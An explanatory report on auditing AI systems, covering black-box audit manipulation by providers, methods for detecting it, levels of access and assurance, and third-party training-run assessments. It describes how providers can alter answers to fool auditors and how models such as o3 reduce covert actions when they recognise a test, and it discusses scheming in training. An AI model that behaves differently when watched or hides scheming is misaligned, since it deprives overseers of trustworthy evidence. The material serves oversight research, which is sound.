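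The tests that exposed Volkswagen were meant to show European legislators that low emissions from diesel cars were feasible. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation, wanted evidence from diesel cars sold in the US and requested proposals in November 2012. A team at West Virginia University's Center for Alternative Fuels, Engines, and Emissions (CAFEE) took on the work. Between March and May 2013, the team tested three vehicles in a laboratory and on the road, driving each more than 1,500 miles in California (CAFEE, 2019). The road tests were decisive because the software did not recognise ordinary driving as a test. Neither the manufacturer's own checks on cars already in use nor EPA's laboratory checks had indicated a problem.

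The road tests revealed the excess pollution but not its cause. The team submitted its final report in May 2014, and Volkswagen gave notice of a voluntary recall that December. Its engineers admitted to using a "defeat device" only in September 2015. According to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a statement from California's air regulator, CARB, the university's analysis raised the questions that led the two agencies to the software. Exposing the device therefore took both outsiders who could measure emissions independently and regulators who could follow up. It also helped that anyone could buy and drive one of these cars, whereas outsiders have no such access to an AI model that a company uses only internally.

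People also behave better for inspectors in less dishonest ways. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 hospitals in England's National Health Service in which patients found the wards cleaner during inspection periods. The managers may have hidden nothing, but a reader who took the inspection results as typical of the year would still have been misled.

AI companies can also choose the version of a model that suits each test. Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that Llama 4's published results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. A reader who sees several scores under one product name will assume that they all came from a single model. A company could also alter its answers to an auditor's queries while leaving ordinary users' answers unchanged. An AI system may also behave differently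 when it recognises a test.

### Audit washing

A company can misuse an audit without manipulating it. The simplest way is to treat an accurate finding as support for a broader claim that nobody examined. Critics call this audit washing when the company's main purpose is to improve its reputation. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) warns that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing".

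Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, claimed that its software was 100% accurate across all demographic groups when tested with a method the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had used on such software. Readers could easily mistake the mention of the ACLU for an endorsement. Even if the figure was right, it had no bearing on how Clearview had collected its images of faces, which was the subject of legal actions in California, Illinois and the European Union. Raji and colleagues cite this as an example of a company using an audit to disguise deeper failures.

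HireVue's audit shows how a company can make a narrow result hard to question. The company announced the findings through its own public relations channels and required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the report. Those who signed could learn that the auditors had looked at only one assessment but could not freely tell others, so everyone else had only HireVue's summary.

AI safety tests are easy to misuse in the same way because a company's risks depend on much more than its model. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system or organisation from one part of it. For example, a good test might show that a model refuses to help with cyberattacks, but not that the company could stop a thief from copying the model and removing its safeguards. If the company then calls itself "independently audited for safety", the phrase may be misleading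 even if each word is defensible.

Buyers can encourage audit washing by asking only whether an audit report exists. Corporate Compliance Insights describes purchasing departments that demanded a SOC 2 report, received it and moved on. Such customers give a supplier little reason to pay for a careful audit when a cheap one will satisfy them. Kelly (2026), in *Boardroom*, a column for internal auditors, urges boards to question the reliability of firms that offer cheap and easy assurance.

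Supporters of self-auditing sometimes offer it as a substitute for government oversight. Raji and colleagues report that Kai-Fu Lee, an AI investor, suggested in 2021 that internal audits might be "better than regulations". In the remark they quote, however, Lee was speaking of companies' environmental and social reporting, and he thought a "self-monitoring mechanism" might work better than regulation if there were third-party watchdogs and shareholders began to care. Without that outside scrutiny, the claim that self-reports make oversight unnecessary is circular, because the self-reports are what an overseer would need to check.

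### When a duty to disclose discourages inquiry

One response to selective reporting would be to make companies publish every test they run. This could backfire in the way the software association BSA warned of, especially where a team repeats a test to find failures. Suppose a safety team wants to try 27 ways of provoking a model into dangerous conduct. If the company must publish all 27 results, a nervous manager has a reason to approve only one test. The company could then no longer pick the most flattering of 27 results to publish, but it could miss failures that the other 26 tests would have revealed and still truthfully report that it found none.

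Evidence from other fields on the effects of disclosure is mixed. Raji and colleagues cite one study in which food businesses complied better with safety rules once inspectors' findings became public, and others in which similar schemes had little effect. An analysis of restaurant grading in ten jurisdictions found that grades were inflated and inconsistent, and the grading drew inspectors away from more serious hazards. None of this shows that companies stop looking for their own faults when they have to publish them. The incentive to stop looking is clear enough that regulators should take it seriously, but the evidence doesn't justify a company using it as a reason to avoid all disclosure.

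Some disclosure rules let companies correct faults privately. In the US, a public board inspects the accounting firms that audit listed companies. The board does not publish the deficiencies its inspectors find if the firm fixes them within 12 months. This gives the firm a reason to cooperate, and the board still knows about the fault even though the public does not. But a year may be too long for AI companies. Gomez and colleagues estimated that major releases come roughly 110 days apart. At that pace, a company could replace its model three times before the public learned of a fault in the first one.

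A narrower duty could cover only the results that a company uses in public. A company that advertised a test score would have to state how many variants and repetitions it had tried and how it chose the score it published. Its other experiments could stay private. Under this rule, Meta would have had to disclose that it had tested 27 variants, but not the scores of the other 26.

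## What an auditor can learn by querying a system from outside

A disclosure rule still depends on a company describing its own tests truthfully. Outsiders can reduce that dependence by running tests themselves. Many have only black-box access, which means they can send inputs to a system and see its outputs but can't examine anything else. The road tests that exposed Volkswagen were black-box tests. But a provider, the company that runs the system, can often recognise a test and pass it without changing its product. Volkswagen's cars recognised tests in the laboratory.

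### How a black-box audit works

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a bank's automated lending system treats two groups of applicants alike. The auditor assembles a set of loan applications and submits them through an interface that the bank has opened for the audit. The system returns an approval or a refusal for each one. The auditor then computes a measure from the answers, such as the gap in approval rates:

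gap = (approvals in group A ÷ applications from group A) − (approvals in group B ÷ applications from group B)

If the gap exceeds a tolerance set in advance, the bank fails the audit. This measure is convenient because the auditor does not need to know which applicants deserved a loan. That also makes the measure easy to manipulate, because the bank can change any answer without making it look wrong.

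Suppose the auditor sends 1,000 applications, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. The system approves 450 from group A and 40 from group B, so the approval rates are 50% and 40%, a gap of 10 percentage points. If the bank reports ten of group B's refusals as approvals, both rates become 50% and the gap disappears. The bank has changed 1% of its answers to the auditor and none of its decisions about real customers. Closing the gap by reporting group A's approvals as refusals would take 90 changes, because each one moves that group's rate by only a ninth of a percentage point.

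Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give the general rule for the smallest number of changes that will do:

changes needed = (gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group

With a tolerance of five points, the bank would need only five changes.

### Why a recognised audit can certify the wrong thing

Providers can often tell when they are being audited, because the regulator may have to announce the audit or its questions may arrive through an interface that nobody else uses. Godinot's team recounts a 2025 Reuters investigation of Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching the advertisements Meta runs. Reuters reported that Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators were using to look for scam advertisements, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what they turned up.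 The regulators saw fewer scam advertisements, although Meta had not introduced systematic checks on its advertisers.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since revised) proves that an auditor who has only the audit interface cannot detect any manipulation that brings the measured result within the limit. An honest provider with a compliant system could have given exactly the same answers. The auditor correctly finds that the interface complies, but learns nothing about the system that customers use.

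The result assumes that the provider knows the questions and the measure, and can change its answers however it likes. It also assumes that the auditor has no other evidence about how the system behaves, and that at least one set of answers would pass, since otherwise every provider would fail and the audit would be pointless. This is a worst case, and an auditor can improve their chances by making any of these assumptions false.

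### Flexible models are harder to audit

A provider can answer every question honestly and still mislead an auditor by changing the system afterwards. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) studied a provider that tells the auditor what type of model it uses, answers truthfully, and later switches to another model of the same type. The new model has to give the same answers to the audited questions, so repeating them won't reveal the switch, but it can treat people outside the audit differently.

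How much an auditor can infer from a sample of a model's answers depends on the model's capacity, which is roughly its ability to fit any pattern of answers, even a random one. A simple scoring formula has little capacity, so a few hundred of its answers largely settle how it will treat other people. A model with very high capacity can reproduce the audited answers and still treat people outside the audit in any way.

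Suppose the auditor has somehow covered 10% of all possible applicants in each group. In the extreme case, the provider could approve or refuse the entire remaining 90% of either group. Each group's approval rate could then lie anywhere in a range 90 points wide, and the gap between them anywhere in a range 180 points wide. Before the audit the range was 200 points, so the audit has ruled out very little. If s_A and s_B are the shares of each group that the auditor has covered, then:

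width of the range of possible gaps = 2 − s_A − s_B

Here a width of 2 means 200 points. The formula depends only on the shares, not on which applicants the auditor chose, so for models that can fit any pattern, no choice of questions does better than a random sample with the same share of each group.

Godinot and his co-authors tested four families of model in 500 settings, using three datasets on pupils' exam results, criminal defendants' reoffending and adults' incomes. The auditor queried a random 10% of each dataset. The range of possible gaps grew with the models' capacity. For the most flexible models, it came close to the maximum on the exam and income data. The effect was weaker on the reoffending data, where no model had much capacity.

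The most accurate models for the income and reoffending data had low capacity and were easy to audit, so an honest provider would probably choose one. But a provider that wanted to frustrate auditors could choose the setting that was hardest to audit and usually lose less than 1% in accuracy. The study tested fairly small models that sort people into two classes, not language models, which are far larger and can presumably fit many more patterns.

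### Questions with known answers

An auditor can catch altered answers by including questions for which they already know the deployed system's answer, perhaps from querying it earlier through the bank's public website. If the bank gives a different answer during the audit, the auditor has evidence that it treats auditors differently from customers.

Suppose the auditor knows the true answers to 50 of the 1,000 applications, and the bank, which does not know which 50, changes ten answers. The chance that at least one changed answer is among the 50 is:

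1 − C(990, 50) ÷ C(1000, 50) ≈ 40%

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the share of all possible choices of 50 applications that avoid all ten changed answers. The bank would therefore go undetected about 60% of the time. To raise the chance of detection to 95%, the auditor would need to know about 258 answers.

Godinot and his colleagues' 2026 paper uses a simpler approximation that allows for a provider recognising some of these questions:

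chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m ÷ n)^k

Here n is the number of questions, m the number of changed answers, k the number of known-answer questions, and q the probability that the provider fails to recognise one. With q = 1, the formula gives 39.5% for the bank. If the bank recognises half of the known-answer questions and leaves their answers unchanged, q is 0.5 and the chance falls to 22%.

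The auditor can do much better by making the groups equal in size. With 500 applications from each, hiding a 10-point gap takes 50 changes instead of 10, and an auditor with 50 known answers would catch at least one change about 93% of the time. Keeping the original groups and doubling the known answers to 100 would raise the chance to only 65%.

A single mismatch is strong evidence only if the system always gives the same answer to the same input. Many language models do not, because their output is partly random. The bank may also have updated its system since the auditor collected the answers, so the auditor should collect them shortly before the audit.

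### Prior knowledge of the task

An auditor who doesn't know what the deployed system would output can still check for manipulation by using cases with known correct answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) examines audits in which the auditor keeps a set of such cases private. If the provider gets too many of them wrong, the auditor suspects manipulation, because changing answers to equalise results between two groups usually reduces accuracy.

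The researchers simulated this with models that predicted whether a person had a job from US census records, and features such as a smile from photographs of celebrities. Manipulation could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. The researchers then set the limit on errors using the accuracy of the best model they had trained, and increased the number of questions from 100 to 5,000. For smiles, the gap a provider could hide within that limit fell to zero. For another facial feature and both kinds of employment model, some of the gap remained hidden however many questions the auditor asked.

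The difference comes from how hard the task is. Good models recognise smiles reliably, so extra errors stand out. On a harder task, even models that haven't been manipulated make many mistakes, so manipulated answers are hard to distinguish from ordinary errors. If the bank's system normally misjudges about 150 of 1,000 applicants, give or take around 11 by chance, ten more errors will not look suspicious.

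The method also fails if the correct answers would give both groups equal approval rates, because changes that equalise the groups may then leave the answers looking just as plausible. The reference cases must stay private, because a provider that knows which answers the auditor considers plausible can choose a set that is both plausible and fair. A public dataset therefore gives the auditor no protection.

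### Comparing the audit with what users see

The Volkswagen case suggests that auditors can check a system more directly by comparing the answers they get with those everyone else gets. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found significant discrepancies between the data TikTok supplied through its official research interface and what appeared on its public one. These might have been faults rather than deception, but nobody looking only at the official data would have noticed them.

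Garcia Bourrée and colleagues develop this check in the same paper as their result on undetectable manipulation. The two sources do not have to match perfectly. For example, a hiring system's audit interface might have a field for gender, while its public page accepts only a CV. The auditor could guess gender from the last letter of the applicant's first name, a rule that was right for 94.2% of the French names in the experiment. About six comparisons in 100 would then disagree even if the provider were honest. The auditor accuses the provider only if clearly more comparisons disagree than this error rate would produce.

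To test the method, the researchers trained a model to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. It gave women the favourable answer at 24% of the rate for men, below the 80% benchmark in US employment guidelines. A simulated provider then changed unfavourable answers for women to favourable ones, but only on the audit interface. Once it had changed 32% of them, an auditor who saw only that interface would have passed the model. An auditor who checked 127 of 750 queries against the public version detected the manipulation 70% of the time, with a 5% risk of accusing an honest provider.

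The comparison works only if the provider cannot recognise the auditor on the public interface. Auditors can make themselves harder to recognise by changing their network addresses and imitating ordinary users. They must also measure the error rate of their matching method independently of the provider, which could otherwise overstate it to make the extra disagreements look normal. The check cannot be used on a model that a company runs only internally, because there is no public version to compare.

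### Tests for a substituted model

A language model's provider may swap the model itself rather than alter individual answers. Some companies sell access to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a company could save money by substituting a smaller model or a quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. The company could make the swap for only a fraction of requests, or recognise well-known test questions and send those to the genuine model.

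Simple checks do badly against these tactics. Asking a model what it is may reveal its family, such as Gemma or Llama, but rarely its size or whether it is quantized, and hidden instructions can make it name a different model. Cai's team also trained software to tell the original models' text from that of their quantized copies, but its accuracy was close to 50%, or chance. A statistical test that compares a provider's answers with those of a genuine copy detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and mixing in genuine answers weakened the test further on larger models.

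*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could detect an auditor's specially constructed queries and reroute them to the model it claims to offer. An auditor therefore needs queries that resemble normal use.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, describe a newer test that uses ordinary prompts. The auditor runs their own copy of the claimed model and measures how surprising that copy finds each answer. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and give a probability to every token that could come next. The score for an answer is:

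z = Σ(s_t − H_t) ÷ √(Σσ_t²)

For each token t, the surprise s_t is the negative logarithm of the probability the claimed model gave it. H_t is the average surprise under the model's own probabilities at that point, and σ_t² is the variance of that surprise. A score above 3 means the answer's surprise is more than three standard deviations above the average expected for the claimed model's own writing.

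Honest providers complicate this by running the same model with different settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. These settings tend to shift all of a provider's answers together, whereas occasional substitution makes only a few look odd. The test therefore finds the single temperature that best centres the whole batch, then counts the answers that still score above 3. The researchers allowed five to eight of these in 200 before flagging a provider, depending on the model and the type of request.

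The researchers tried the test on 26 honest services offering two open-weight models, and it wrongly flagged each service at most 6.9% of the time. They also tried it on mixtures in which a substitute wrote 10% of the answers. With 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In a comparison on short answers, two earlier methods, including the rank-based test, detected no substitutions. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and used a few minutes of graphics processor time. The researchers work for TokenRhythm Technologies, the company that developed the test, so these results would be more convincing if others reproduced them.

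The test is poor at detecting a substitute that closely resembles the claimed model. When the substitute was the previous release, run on its developer's own platform and giving long answers, the test caught it at most 7% of the time. The test can also flag providers that haven't swapped the model. One provider openly adds its own instructions to users' requests, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones. A positive result may therefore have an innocent explanation, and the auditor should ask for one before alleging fraud.

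More importantly for audits of frontier companies, Mei and colleagues' test requires a copy of the claimed model, which outsiders don't have if the company keeps the weights secret. Even with a copy, the test can confirm only which model answered the auditor's questions, not whether that model is safe.

### Hiding the questions from the provider

In August 2026, Godinot and colleagues proposed an oblivious audit, in which the provider does not learn which answers the auditor has read. The two sides agree on a large set of questions. The provider answers all of them and sends the auditor a short code that prevents the provider from changing its answers later. The auditor then picks a random sample and reads those answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching a database entry without revealing which one was fetched.

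When an auditor hides its queries among many others, the provider can no longer correct only the answers the auditor will check. If Japan's regulators had been able to hide their searches among thousands of others, Meta would have had to clean up all of them to be confident of the same result.

Hiding the sample makes manipulation easier to detect only if it leads the provider to change a larger share of its answers. Suppose the bank has to answer 10,000 applications, 1,000 of them from the smaller group, and the auditor reads 1,000 in all. Closing a 10-point gap across the whole set now takes 100 changes rather than ten, but that is still 1% of the answers, so an auditor with 50 known answers would detect the manipulation only about 40% of the time. However, the gap in the auditor's sample might by chance be larger than the gap in the full set, so a cautious provider has to change more than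 100 answers to be reasonably sure of passing.

The researchers estimated the benefit on three datasets, assuming a provider that needed to hide half of its gap and wanted an 80% chance of passing. With 50 known answers, the chance of detecting manipulation of the gap between racial groups in the reoffending data rose from 68% to 90%. On a set of tweets grouped by language, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%. The smaller language group made up about 8% of the candidate set and the original gap was under one percentage point, so hiding half of it took very few changes.

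These figures probably overstate how well the method detects manipulation. The researchers used a cautious bound on sampling error, so they assumed that the provider would erase its entire gap, which meant changing 156 answers in the reoffending data. A rough calculation with the normal distribution suggests that changing about 94 would give the provider an 80% chance of passing and lower the chance of detection from 90% to about 75%.

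Computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle. Retrieving an answer from a 128-kilobyte database took about a millisecond, and the largest candidate set in the experiments, with 36,450 yes-or-no answers, would fill less than five kilobytes. Getting the provider to take part may be harder, and the researchers assume that a regulator can compel it. The candidate set also has to resemble the cases the system handles in real use. Even then, the provider can doctor its answers across the whole set, so the auditor still needs known answers or other independent evidence to detect the doctoring.

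### What failing and passing are worth

A violation found through black-box testing is real evidence, because a provider has little reason to make its own system look worse than it is. The auditor still has to rule out chance. In the original example, with only 100 applicants in the smaller group, a 10-point gap would arise by luck roughly one time in 20 even if the system treated both groups alike. With 500 applicants in each group, luck would be a much less plausible explanation. A single result can settle some questions, such as whether a language model can produce working instructions for a weapon, regardless of how it responded to other people.

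A clean result depends much more on the provider's honesty. Take again a reader who thinks there is a 20% chance of a breach, and suppose that any provider in breach would alter its answers to pass. If compliant providers pass 95% of the time, a pass with no independent evidence would raise the reader's estimate slightly, to about 21%, because providers in breach always pass and compliant ones occasionally fail. Adding 50 known answers to the unbalanced audit would lower the estimate to about 14%, and balancing the groups as well would lower it to about 2%. These figures assume that the provider cannot recognise the known-answer questions.

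Even if the provider is honest, a clean result is only weak evidence against rare failures. If a model gives no dangerous answers in 1,000 independent attempts, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 in every million similar conversations. The model may also have behaved better because it detected that it was being tested.

Black-box tests are most useful when the auditor can compare the results with something the provider does not control. Cai and colleagues point to protected hardware that could prove which model is running, though providers would have to adopt it. Godinot and colleagues concluded from their 2024 work on capacity that regulators should either have more than black-box access or require providers to supply certificates that an auditor can check with little effort.

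## Levels of access and the claims each can support

An auditor who can do more than query a model can examine either the inside of the model or the records and people around it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) treats these as separate kinds of access and argues that a rigorous audit needs both. White-box access lets the auditor study and change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and read its activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). Grey-box access gives a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each word it wrote. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documentation, deployment details and the company's own test results.

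*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) still uses these terms to sort the evidence for an audit, but researchers define them differently. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning (training a model further on new examples) as white-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts most fine-tuning as grey-box. A list of what the auditors could do is therefore more informative than the label.

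Outside investigators usually start with the least access. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical white-box investigator is the company that owns the model. A regulator who arrives after an incident typically has black-box access and needs the company's cooperation to get more.

### What the inside of a model can reveal

A black-box auditor looks for dangerous behaviour by trying different inputs, but there are far too many to try them all. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a request contains one particular three-word phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion such phrases, and a million queries would cover about one in 125 million of them.

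White-box access lets an auditor direct the search more precisely. The auditor can calculate a gradient, which measures how much a small change to each part of the input would push the model towards the forbidden answer. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so an auditor who could only send queries, and who changed one number at a time, would need about 150,000 queries to learn what one gradient calculation provides. Cleverer methods need fewer queries, but they only estimate the gradient, which a white-box auditor can compute exactly. Text is harder to search this way because words can't be changed by small amounts, though researchers have found partial solutions. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 through white-box work on an openly available model, then tried them on the closed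 models.

Fine-tuning helps an auditor find out whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or has it but doesn't show it. In several studies that Casper and colleagues cite, training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. If an ability comes back that easily, the auditor can conclude that anyone who stole the weights could use it too. If it doesn't come back after a serious attempt, that is some evidence that the model never had it.

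Activations can support claims about conversations nobody has tested. For example, an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics could train a simple classifier to guess from the activations whether a user has said they are conservative or liberal. If no classifier can tell, the model is probably not adjusting its answers to this information. One failed classifier is weaker evidence because a better one might succeed. Casper and colleagues describe these methods as imperfect.

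The case for white-box access has strengthened as models have learned to recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with Miles Brundage's organisation AVERI, describes an experiment Apollo ran with OpenAI on the model o3. When the researchers removed passages in which the model reasoned that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access doesn't allow.

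Reading a model's written reasoning may not be enough either. Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, while the model mentioned such awareness at a rate of 0.8%. If the method was accurate, an auditor who relied on the written reasoning would have missed most cases.

Apollo Research recommends that outside evaluators get at least the model's raw reasoning, its activations, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a company can suppress a model's awareness of tests by altering its activations, Apollo says outside evaluators should be able to do so too. More generally, it recommends giving them whatever access the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Under this last rule, nobody has to decide in the abstract how much access is enough, but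 it would do little to improve audits of a company whose own tests were shallow. Apollo has an interest in getting more access because it tests models for the large AI companies, but the o3 result is a good reason to distrust a black-box test that finds no deception.

Internal evidence can also make a report look better supported than it is. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model write reports on 60 policy passages. Giving it data from inside another small model, instead of notes on the passage, raised the number of citations per report from about four to about ten. But reviewers' average score for how well the passage supported the report's claims fell from 4.52 to 3.25 out of 5.

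Yoo then supplied internal data that belonged to a different passage. In 39 of the 60 cases, the report was largely right about the policy but badly misused the irrelevant evidence, and only three of those 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak. A policy passage can be understood without looking inside a model, so this was not a test of white-box audits in general. But it suggests that auditors can check their evidence by scrambling the internal data. If they would still reach the same conclusion, the real data isn't supporting it.

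### What records and staff can reveal

Outside-the-box access helps auditors choose better tests and trace faults to their source. For example, if the people who rated a model's answers during training all came from one social group, the auditor can test for that group's biases. Internal test results show which areas the company has tested and which it has neglected. Casper and colleagues also cite researchers who examined widely used training datasets and found hateful material and child sexual abuse material that others had overlooked.

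Records and interviews are also the main evidence about a company's conduct. They can show whether staff ran the tests the company describes, what the results were and who knew about them. White-box access can't replace them, because a model's weights don't show who read a warning or decided to release the model anyway.

An auditor may also have access to records of what a model did but not to the model itself. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the three outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face could not query the main OpenAI model involved. The researchers could study what its agents had done, but could not test whether the model would do the same in slightly different circumstances.

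### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors examine more of the company and take less of what it tells them on trust. The level describes only the auditor's confidence, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

An **AAL-1 (limited assurance)** audit of one system takes between a few weeks and a few months. Auditors query several versions of the model, read its reasoning and can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. They also see limited internal information and interview key staff. They take the company's statements largely at face value, including its account of how it trained the model. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but not gaps between the company's documents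 and what its staff do. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Audits at this level are already feasible, and Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate their cost at $300,000 to $600,000.

An **AAL-2** audit provides moderate assurance. It takes months and covers company practices as well as one or more systems. Auditors get grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, and records of the company's decisions and how it allocated its computing power. They interview staff in several departments and repeat some of the company's tests. This can expose carelessness and selective reporting in the areas they examine, but they still assume that their samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. The estimated cost is $1 million or more.

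In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if companies invested in standard methods and protection for their secrets. METR's work inside Anthropic and Apollo's four months at OpenAI have some of its features, but that alone doesn't make either one an AAL-2 audit. AAL-2 also has other requirements, such as cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. In April, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found little consensus on what these assessments should cover or how outsiders should carry them out.

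**AAL-3, high assurance.** Auditors work with the company for several years, and someone other than the company pays them. They have white-box access to all its models, see its training data and safety-related messages, and can examine any system or decision. They review major decisions as managers make them. They still assume that the monitoring equipment works as intended and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. They should find most concealment, including large training runs that the company did not disclose. In January, Brundage and colleagues called this level very difficult at best, and thought it might be ready in early 2027 if significant investment began soon.

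**AAL-4, very high assurance.** Verification is continuous, and the auditors also check the monitoring equipment. They use hardware attestation, in which a chip issues a signed statement about the code it is running, and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Several separate teams that share no tools or suppliers inspect sites without warning. Auditors must still trust that nobody has invented a completely new way to evade these checks or found an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. AAL-4 was infeasible in January, and the same authors optimistically estimated that it would become feasible in late 2027. They expect AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits to cost several million dollars a year.

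### Why only AAL-4 can rule out deception

An audit at any level of access might catch a company lying, because a single forged record or candid employee could be enough. Ruling out deception is much harder, because the auditors have to eliminate every way the company could have deceived them.

Take a company that wants to hide a training run. Auditors could look for it by accounting for all the company's computing power:

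unexplained use = number of chips × days − recorded use

Suppose the company declares 10,000 chips. Over 30 days, they could provide 300,000 chip-days of computing. The company records 285,000 chip-days of work and says chips were idle or under repair for the other 15,000. A secret run of 3,000 chip-days would fit easily within those 15,000. Automatic meters could narrow this gap by recording when each chip was actually idle.

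But the company supplied the number of chips, and the meters run on its machines. If it has rented another 1,000 chips elsewhere or altered the meters' software, the figures will still add up and the secret run won't appear in them. An AAL-3 audit relies on the meters, whereas AAL-4 auditors test them, search for undeclared hardware and offer rewards to employees who report it.

Brundage and colleagues compare this to arms control, where each side assumes the other would cheat if it could, and suggest that AAL-4 might eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the US and China. Even an AAL-4 audit would not quite rule out deception, because, as they acknowledge, no verification system provides an absolute guarantee. Nobody can yet carry out an AAL-4 audit, so a company that says its auditors have ruled out deception is claiming too much.

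### "Appropriate" access in the EU

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the AI Act. It commits signatories to giving evaluators adequate access, information and time. The access may include activations, gradients and the model's reasoning, "as appropriate". The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. A company could use that definition to argue that black-box queries are enough.

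Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each of these three standards. Their levels describe the access evaluators get when testing a model for dangerous capabilities, while Brundage's describe how much confidence an audit of a company can support.

- **Access Level 1 (best practice)** consists of black-box queries, including to versions that don't refuse dangerous requests. Evaluators can read the model's reasoning and switch off its filters. They also learn the standing instructions the model receives, how the safeguards work and broadly what topics the training data covered.
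- **Access Level 2 (state of the art)** adds fine-tuning, word probabilities, the filters' responses and a detailed description of how the company ran its own tests.
- **Access Level 3 (more innovative)** adds activations, gradients, full internal test reports and details of the training data.

They suggest the first level for minor updates and the second for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. The third might suit cases where the decision to release a model depends on the test results. Evaluators would have at least 20 business days at the first two levels and longer at the third. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, but Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

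Charnock and colleagues think companies can clearly provide Access Level 2. They consider it unlikely to create significant security risks, and they think existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with any that remain. They report that companies had already provided many parts of it on different occasions, but they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

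A weakness of this approach is that the Code defines best practice as whatever AI providers accept as best. If every company gave evaluators little access, that could become the standard. Charnock and colleagues partly guard against this by noting that best practice may not be enough to comply and that the levels will need updating. Apollo already wants regulators to treat activations as part of state-of-the-art access. But *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission on the draft Code in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that "non-restrictive" access for evaluators went far beyond existing norms.

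### Assessing how a company trained its model

An evaluator who sees only the finished model may miss behaviour that appeared earlier in training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) focuses mainly on scheming, where an AI secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo argues that a finished model could escape detection only if it chose well when to scheme and its reasoning was too obscure for investigators to predict how it would act in other situations. An earlier version might have been clumsier or easier to understand.

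One of the three kinds of assessment Apollo proposes is a checkpoint evaluation, in which outsiders test copies of the model that the company saved at different points in training. The company can run the tests for them, but direct access is better because it lets the evaluators follow up on strange results. They might find that a tendency to seek power grew and later disappeared, but they could not tell from these tests whether the training had rewarded it.

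In a data inspection, evaluators examine the example answers the model learned from, the tasks and scoring systems the company used to reward it, and the model's attempts at those tasks. This could show whether the model schemed during its real training and was rewarded for it. Evaluators may also be able to tell whether the cause was one faulty dataset, which is fairly easy to fix, or a pressure common to hundreds of tasks.

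In a process review, the company shows evaluators what its staff noticed during training and how they responded. Each response may be reasonable, but together they can hide a problem. For example, if staff repeatedly respond to alarming reasoning by training the model on more pleasant examples, the model may learn to write pleasant reasoning without changing its behaviour. Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much of this training is acceptable.

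The three kinds of assessment expose different secrets. Training data is mostly valuable in bulk, so a company can protect it by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much leaves them. An evaluator could remember a new training method after reading two sentences about it, and companies usually protect such methods with non-disclosure agreements. Apollo thinks companies would accept process reviews much more readily than data inspections. It suggests starting data inspections on old training runs, or on the short stretch of training between two checkpoints that behave differently.

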